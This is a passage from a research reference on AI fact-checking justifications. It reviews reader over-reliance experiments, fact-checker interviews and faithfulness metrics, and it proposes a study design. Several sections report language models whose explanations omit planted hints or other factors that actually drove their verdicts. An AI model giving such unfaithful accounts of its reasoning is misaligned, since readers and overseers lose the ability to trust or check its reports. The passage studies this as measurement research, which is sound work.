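The 46% in the group without a verdict are people who reached the same wrong answer as GPT-3.5 on their own. The rise to 65% therefore combines the effects of seeing the reasons and being told an answer. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, both groups saw the AI's answer, but the people with explanations had no source text to check it against. Only Warren and colleagues added reasons to a verdict while leaving the evidence in place, and they found no clear effect.

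Access to evidence probably matters a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee that readers will catch mistakes. In Si and colleagues' study, people given both an explanation and ten paragraphs of evidence, averaging 188 words each, were right on only 43% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Warren and colleagues' participants had two documents and explanations that referred to specific passages in them. Shorter evidence and more precise references may have made mistakes easier to find, although nobody has varied the two separately.

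The time limit may matter less than people's incentive to finish quickly. Warren and colleagues allowed five minutes per claim, but Si and colleagues set no limit, and their participants took only about one minute with an explanation. A crowdworker on a fixed fee earns more per hour by finishing quickly, and someone scrolling past the flood post has even less reason to open a 2019 news page. None of these experiments tested people who came across a justification while doing something else.

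The share of wrong verdicts can also affect how people respond to them. When half the verdicts are wrong and some come with a certainty of 31%, people have good reason to be suspicious. If a system is nearly always right, people have little reason to practise rejecting its verdicts, so they may accept a larger share of its mistakes but could still be misled less often overall. If 5% of verdicts are wrong and people accept 65% of those, they are misled on about 3% of claims, compared with about 18% if half the verdicts are wrong and they accept 35.5% of those.

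Readers also differ in how they respond to explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people gave up their own answer for an AI's suggestion. With text explanations, people with no experience of AI switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between the two. People with experience switched less often, especially when the AI was wrong (51.1% when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong).

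### What fact-checkers need

Professional fact-checkers want to use a justification differently, because they have to defend the verdict afterwards. In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from countries including Ukraine, Argentina, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and India for about an hour each in mid-2024. Nine raised the need to replicate a fact-check, nine the need to verify its evidence, and eight the need to know what the system was uncertain about.

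Several interviewees check a system's output much as an editor checks their work. A journalist in the United States would click through to every source to make sure it matched the AI's account of it. A Polish fact-checker avoided paid tools for recognising AI-generated content because readers could not use them to repeat the check. The interviewees also wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official statements and original photos. One Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news reports because they add interpretation, whereas automated systems tend to rely on such secondary sources.

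These people would want more than the two sentences about the flood post. They would want a link to the 2019 page, its publication date, and the name of the search tool that found it. They would also want to know which of the shop signs the system read, which listing it matched, and what it looked for but failed to find, such as the photographer or an original file. If the missing evidence matters, a fact-checker can phone someone who might have it, as one interviewee did when she could not verify a figure herself and asked environmental experts whether it was realistic.

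A system can faithfully report its searches and the pages it opened by copying them from a log. Reporting the model's reasons faithfully is harder, because the log doesn't show how the model weighed what it found. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations should trace the model's reasoning path as well as cite specific evidence, but current systems can't be relied on to report that path faithfully.

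Only three of the ten interviewees brought up faithfulness. The conversations were open, so the other seven may still have thought it important. But a fact-checker who can repeat every step may have less need to know what led the model to its verdict. If the 2019 page exists and the photo matches, the post is false even if the model would have refuted any flood photo. Faithfulness matters more when the fact-checker must decide how much to trust the system on the next post, or when a claim depends on a judgment that nobody can look up.

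The interviewees also had trouble describing their own reasoning. Some mentioned instinct or a gut feeling built up over years, though they argued from evidence when they published. A human fact-check therefore may not faithfully record how its author reached the verdict either. Newsrooms compensate by having other people check the work. At one organisation, everyone on the team has to agree before an article appears, and one journalist had redone the fact-check of a single story about seven times.

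Explanations may also help professionals less than they help the public. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which written explanations helped ordinary readers identify false information but didn't help journalists. With only ten interviews of their own, they can't establish how common any need is. The interviewees volunteered, spoke English with the researchers, and described tools that are now more than two years old. Those who worked in other languages found many tools less reliable outside English, so a justification that an English-speaking fact-checker can easily retrace may be of little use to a colleague in Nigeria or India.

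### Fitting the justification to the reader

Some ordinary readers might prefer a shorter text than a fact-checker needs, and others would prefer a longer one. Wen and colleagues built PERPL, their October 2026 rewriting system, to give each reader a suitable version. It is a small model, with 4 billion parameters, that works from a profile of the reader's age, gender, education, news habits, interests, reliance on deliberation and intuition, and open-mindedness.

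A language model received each profile and picked the version that such a person would supposedly prefer. No human readers took part. To teach PERPL how tastes differ, Wen and colleagues looked for pairs of simulated readers who made opposite choices between the same two explanations. This kept PERPL from learning only to write in a way that everyone likes.

They tested it on 271 claims with ten profiles each. Three language models played the readers, and PERPL's version beat the original explanation in 85% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the model. Wen and colleagues also compared each version with one that PERPL had written for a different, randomly chosen profile. They showed every pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it stayed the same:

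| Model playing the reader | Preferred the version for its own profile | Preferred the version for another profile | Choice changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.9% | 13.4% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.6% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

PERPL clearly adapts its text to the profile in ways that other models can detect. Qwen3.8 had also supplied the preferences for training, so the other two rows are the fairer test. In both, about a third of the choices depended on which version came first, which suggests many of the differences were slight. We also don't know whether a real person with a given profile would make the same choices.

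The simulated readers did not always prefer the more accurate rewrites. They preferred Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites to the originals 83% to 86% of the time, even though about 17% of those rewrites failed the check against the evidence. GPT-6 Astra's rewrites almost always passed the check, but two of the three simulated readers preferred them to the originals less often than they did Sonnet's. A developer who chose a model by preference alone could therefore choose the less accurate one.

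Suiting a reader's tastes might even make a justification less useful to them. For the claim about carbon dioxide, PERPL wrote versions ranging from a single line to two paragraphs, and the longer ones were for profiles with high deliberation. The single line, written for a young man with low deliberation and high intuition, is correct and easy to read but mentions no evidence for him to check. If people who rely on intuition are also more likely to accept a wrong verdict, PERPL would be giving the least evidence to the readers who most need to check the verdict.

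The test couldn't reveal this problem because Wen and colleagues took the verdict accompanying each explanation as given. They also left out claims without enough evidence, for which a short, confident explanation could do the most harm. They plan to collect preferences from real people, which would show whether the simulated readers' preferences are realistic, but not whether a young man who read his preferred version of the flood justification would get better at spotting recycled photos.

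## How could one study test faithfulness and usefulness together?

Researchers who test faithfulness rarely show the justifications to readers, and those who run reader experiments usually don't know what determined the verdicts. Separate studies therefore can't show whether more faithful justifications help readers more, or whether readers respond only to how convincing a justification sounds. The two-stage study below could distinguish between these possibilities, but it is this reference's own proposal and nobody has run it.

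Suppose a system wrongly labels the flood post "supported" because the photo has a news channel's logo in the corner. A faithful justification would mention the logo, and a reader might realise that anyone can paste a logo onto a photo. A less faithful one would accurately describe the water and the street but not mention the logo. If faithfulness helps readers, it should help most with wrong verdicts like this one.

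### Stage one: what the verdicts depend on

The test claims should be real and more recent than the model's training data, so that the system can't answer from memory. A third should be supported, a third refuted and a third without enough evidence. Fact-checkers mostly publish refutations, so the researchers would have to add genuine news photos with accurate captions. They would also have to rewrite all the captions in one style, so that the system can't guess the verdict from punctuation. With 80 claims per verdict, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for each verdict and about 6 for all 240 claims.

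The edits below follow the method of Ding and colleagues, and the removal test follows Javadov and colleagues.

| Test | What the researchers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence support | Compare each statement with the image and the saved pages | The share of statements with support |
| Edits to cited details | Change the details one at a time, then together | Whether the verdict and the reasons respond correctly |
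| Modality removal | Withhold the caption, or the image and its search results | Whether the model correctly stated what it relied on |
| Planted hints | Add a false hint that favours a wrong verdict | Whether the verdict follows the hint and, separately, whether the justification mentions it |

The study should report the four results separately. Suppose one system scores 0.95 for evidence support, 0.90 on edits, 0.85 on removal and 0.10 for mentioning hints, while another scores 0.70 on everything. Both average 0.70, but the first system rarely mentions a hint that changed its verdict.

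Even two reasonable measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two of the measures they compare apply to a selected part of the input, $R$. If $s(x)$ is the model's probability for its verdict on the full input, $s(x^R)$ its probability with only $R$, and $s(x^{\setminus R})$ its probability without $R$, then

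$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A faithful selection should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose the system refutes the flood post with a probability of 0.95, using the 2019 news page, a blog that copied it, and the business listing:

| Page cited | With only this page | Sufficiency | Without this page | Comprehensiveness |
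|---|---|---|---|---|
| News page | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Business listing | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Citing the news page scores better on sufficiency, because that page nearly settles the verdict by itself, but citing the listing scores better on comprehensiveness, because the blog can replace the news page. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures rest on different assumptions about what an explanation claims, and that researchers must justify their choice for each use. For the reader experiment, a cautious rule is to call one text more faithful than another only if it does better on at least one of the three behavioural tests (edits, removal and hints) and no worse on the others. The main comparison excludes pairs with conflicting test results.

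### Do the tests detect faithfulness?

To check a faithfulness metric, researchers need cases in which they know the model's real reasons. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built 13 text tasks in which a model's output reveals some of the steps it must have computed. They used these tasks to label 3,066 chains of thought from ten models for faithfulness, and found that most existing metrics did little better than chance. The best metric for whole chains had an AUROC of 0.70 (the probability that it ranks a random faithful text above a random unfaithful one, so 0.5 is chance). The best metric for single steps reached only 0.59, and neither generalized to other settings.

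A test can also work on one model and fail on another. One metric replaces a model's reasoning with dots and measures how much its answer changes. On the simple factual questions that Zaman and Srivastava used, it scored the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time with a Qwen model but 28% of the time with a Gemma model.

Wrong answers are a particular problem for this study because unfaithful reasoning can be harder to detect when the answer is wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several metrics with human labels from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a text-only benchmark. Of the unfaithful chains of reasoning, 69% led to wrong answers. When the answer was right, three metrics had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67, though two of them only after the researchers reversed their scores, and an LLM judge reached 0.830. When the answer was wrong,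 no metric was detectably better than chance, and the judge fell to 0.679.

One of the reversed metrics removes steps from the reasoning and gives a higher faithfulness score when the answer changes more. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can find the answer again without the missing step, so its faithful reasoning gets a low score. Similarly, a fact-checker with two good reasons to refute the flood post could fail a test that makes a single edit, because the other reason may still support its verdict.

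These results depend on labels from people who read the reasoning and looked for signs such as gaps and contradictions. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it applies to these labels. The LLM judge may have scored well partly because it looks for the same signs. Labels based on known computations avoid this problem, but Sun points out that they are tied to the tasks researchers built to produce them.

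The proposed study should therefore first try its tests on fact-checkers whose reasons are known. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes two versions of a 32-billion-parameter language model that could serve as a template. The researchers trained the model to make choices according to randomly generated preferences, then compared those preferences with the ones it reported. Early in training, the model scored 0.82 for its decisions but only about 0.25 for the faithfulness of its reports. Later it scored 0.92 for decisions and 0.83 for faithfulness, although nobody had trained it to report its preferences.

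Researchers could train a VLM to fact-check image-text claims using randomly chosen weights for dates, shop signs and logos. They would keep two versions of the model that give similar verdicts, only one of which reports its weights accurately. If a faithfulness test can't distinguish the two versions, the researchers shouldn't use that test to choose which justifications to show readers.

Results from planted hints also depend on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. A search for set phrases rated 74.4% of the cases faithful, a combination of phrase search and LLM judges rated 82.6% faithful, and a separate judge that required the reasoning to treat the hint as essential rated 69.7% faithful. For one model, the methods differed by 30.6 percentage points. Human reviewers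 should therefore check the mentions of hints in every text shown to readers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, warn that the absence of hint words alone doesn't prove that reasoning is unfaithful. This is another reason to keep the edits and the removal test.

### Two texts for the same verdict

Comparing the system's most faithful justifications with its least faithful ones would be a mistake. If most unfaithful texts accompany wrong verdicts, as they did in *FaithCoT-Bench*, the two groups would also differ in how often the system was right. Readers might then seem to benefit from faithfulness when they had only received easier claims.

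The researchers should instead compare a more faithful justification with a less faithful one for the same claim and verdict. To find such a pair, they could have the system write 20 justifications for that verdict and score each against what stage one showed about it. One might mention the logo that changed the verdict, while another mentions only the street. Both must pass the evidence check, so that the less faithful one isn't simply false. It doesn't matter if the system named the right cause by luck, because the question is how an accurate account affects readers.

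Some of the wrong verdicts should come from hints that turned a right verdict into a wrong one, because the researchers then know a cause of the mistake. Telling a model to choose an answer first and make up reasons afterwards may not produce realistic examples, though it would be easier. Angdembay and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to recognise unfaithful reasoning. Classifiers trained on examples that models were instructed to produce did not generalise to the human-labelled cases, while those trained on hint cases did for some models. The rest of the wrong verdicts should be the system's ordinary mistakes, and the researchers should report results for each kind separately.

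Another option is to train a model to write more faithful explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a word such as "secretly" into a story and checks whether the model mentions the word when, and only when, it changes the decision. But *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) found that training towards one measure of faithfulness did not always improve the others. Training might also change the verdicts, so choosing between texts from a single system is safer.

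The two texts should be about the same length. A longer text has more room to mention the details that mattered, along with others that didn't, and readers may prefer it just because it is longer. People outside the main experiment should rate each text's plausibility without knowing whether the verdict is right. The researchers then keep only pairs with similar ratings. If they edit a text to make it match the other, they have to score its faithfulness again.

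### Four groups of readers

Each reader is randomly assigned to one group for the whole experiment:

- **Verdict only.** Readers see the post and the system's verdict.
- **Highlighting.** They also see marks on the details that stage one found to matter.
- **Less faithful text.** They see the verdict and the less faithful justification.
- **More faithful text.** They see the verdict and the more faithful justification.

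All participants can open the same evidence on the same screen, because without it the experiment would partly measure how readers cope with having nothing to check. Comparing the less faithful text with the verdict alone shows how a convincing text affects readers. Comparing the two texts shows what faithfulness adds when both are about equally convincing. The highlighting group gets much the same information as the group with the more faithful text, so comparing them shows whether putting the reasons into words helps.

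Each reader judges eight posts, two of each type: rightly supported, wrongly supported, rightly refuted and wrongly refuted. Someone who always answers "false" would therefore do no better than chance. Readers accept or reject each verdict and earn a small bonus for each correct choice.

The researchers could save money by scoring the texts and highlights automatically, but such scores may not predict how readers perform. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) compared three automatic scores for heat maps with the accuracy of people who used the maps. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on one set of images, and from −0.12 to 0.07 for the other three combinations of method and images.

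A study also can't rely on readers' ratings to test whether explanations are useful. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), 53% of people judging beer reviews rated expert-written explanations useful, compared with 38% for AI-generated ones, but they did not make better decisions with the expert-written ones.

The researchers should also check that readers took in the difference between the texts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. After the main task, readers could predict the system's verdict on an edited post, such as the same flood photo without the logo. If the more faithful texts don't improve these predictions, readers may have missed the information, and a null result in the main experiment would be weak evidence that the information can't help them.

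### Measuring appropriate reliance

People rely on a system appropriately when they accept its right verdicts and reject its wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured this and found little agreement on how to do it. Sixteen reported accuracy and eight reported how often people agreed with the system, but neither figure shows whether people distinguished good advice from bad. If $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of right and wrong verdicts that readers accept, the main outcome here is

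$$D = a_{\text{right}} - a_{\text{wrong}}$$

A reader who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The study should report both rates as well as $D$, because a text that lowered both rates by ten points would make readers more suspicious but no better at spotting mistakes.

One weakness of $D$ is that people may accept a right verdict because they already agreed with it. Twenty of the 22 experiments dealt with this by asking for people's own answers before showing the advice, at least in part of the work. This allows two further measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out:

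$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. If readers start with the wrong answer on 100 posts that the system gets right, and switch to the right answer on 60 of them, RAIR is 0.6. If they start with the right answer on 50 posts that the system gets wrong, and keep it on 35 of them, RSR is 0.7.

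These measures show more precisely what changed people's minds, but asking for an answer first makes people investigate before they see the justification, which few readers of a fact-check do. Random assignment already handles most of the problem of prior agreement, which should be about equally common in all four groups and so can't easily explain a difference between them. The main experiment should therefore show the verdict from the start. Two extra posts at the end could ask for the reader's own answer first, with RAIR and RSR as secondary results.

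### How many readers?

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people with verdict explanations accepted about 39% of wrong verdicts. Suppose the more faithful text lowers this rate, $p_1$, to $p_2 = 30\%$. The number of independent judgments needed in each of two groups is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. This gives

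$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.39 \times 0.61 + 0.30 \times 0.70)}{0.09^2} \approx 434$$

Each person judges four wrong verdicts. Because some people are generally more trusting than others, four judgments from one person provide less information than four from different people. To correct for this, the researchers have to multiply the number of judgments needed by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of judgments per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.3, so each group needs 434 × 1.3 / 4, or about 142 people.

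The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that a pilot study should check. The next table shows how the number changes with this and other choices.

| Change to the calculation | People per group |
|---|---|
| None | 142 |
| Correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 207 |
| Fall from 39% to 34% instead of 30% | 472 |
| Three comparisons, each tested at 1.67% | 189 |
| Main outcome $D$ instead of wrong verdicts alone | 178 to 256 |

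Adding groups doesn't change the number of people needed in each group if the researchers name the comparison between the two texts as the main one in advance. Four groups of 142 make 568 people. If the researchers want to compare the more faithful text with all three alternatives and keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, they can test each comparison at a third of 5%, which raises the total to 756.

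The last row matters most because $D$ also includes the random variation in how often people accept right verdicts. The row assumes that this rate stays at 76% in both groups. The lower figure applies if trusting people accept both right and wrong verdicts more often, to the same degree, and the higher one applies if the two tendencies are unrelated. A study with 256 people in each of four groups would need to recruit 1,024 people. The average experiment in Raees and Papangelis's review had about 309 participants. Under the same assumptions, Warren and colleagues, with about 70 people per group, could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more in the acceptance of wrong verdicts.

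More people can't make up for too few posts, because if everyone judged the same eight, one unusually obvious logo could produce the whole effect. If 256 people each judged eight posts from a pool of 48, each post would get about 43 judgments.

Mistakes in stage one would weaken the study even more. Suppose the researchers pick the more faithful text in each pair with a test that is right 68% of the time, about what the LLM judge's AUROC of 0.679 on wrong answers implies. The labels would be swapped in the other 32% of pairs. A real effect of 9 points would then appear as about 3 points (9 × (0.68 − 0.32)), and the study would need roughly eight times as many readers. Using fewer pairs with well-established causes would require far fewer readers.

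### What could distort the result

Faithful texts can be useful because they reveal bad reasons, and matching texts for plausibility may exclude the ones that do. "I refuted this post because most flood photos I was trained on were recycled" would be a good warning because it sounds like a bad reason, but raters would give it a low score and the matching would exclude it. The remaining pairs may also be unusual. Siegel and colleagues point out that a competent model's explanations can be faithful simply because it has learned to give reasons that humans find plausible and the most plausible way to decide is also the most accurate. In that case, faithful and plausible texts would often be the same.

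The researchers should therefore report how many pairs the matching excluded and test a sample of those pairs on another group of readers. If more faithful texts help only when they sound worse, readers are benefiting from seeing that a reason is bad. That would be a good argument against training systems to make every justification sound convincing.

Readers may also recognise a famous photo and ignore the justification. Warren and colleagues tried out their claims and replaced those that were too familiar, and researchers running this study should do the same with photos. Before showing the verdict, they should also ask readers whether they have already seen the photo, because a justification that says where it came from could make them think they remember it.

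Half the verdicts in the experiment are wrong. This gives a precise estimate of overreliance, but it may make readers more suspicious than they would be of a more accurate system. A follow-up with one wrong verdict in ten could test this, but it would need many more people or many more judgments per person.

People in an experiment also pay more attention than people scrolling through a social feed. Most of Warren and colleagues' participants opened all the evidence, while an earlier study they cite found that only about 7% of people clicked on links even for health questions. The effect on the result is hard to predict. Faithfulness might matter more in a feed if people read only the justification before deciding, or not at all if they read only the verdict. A second version of the experiment could show the posts in a simulated feed, put the evidence behind a link, and replace the question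 about the verdict with a share button.
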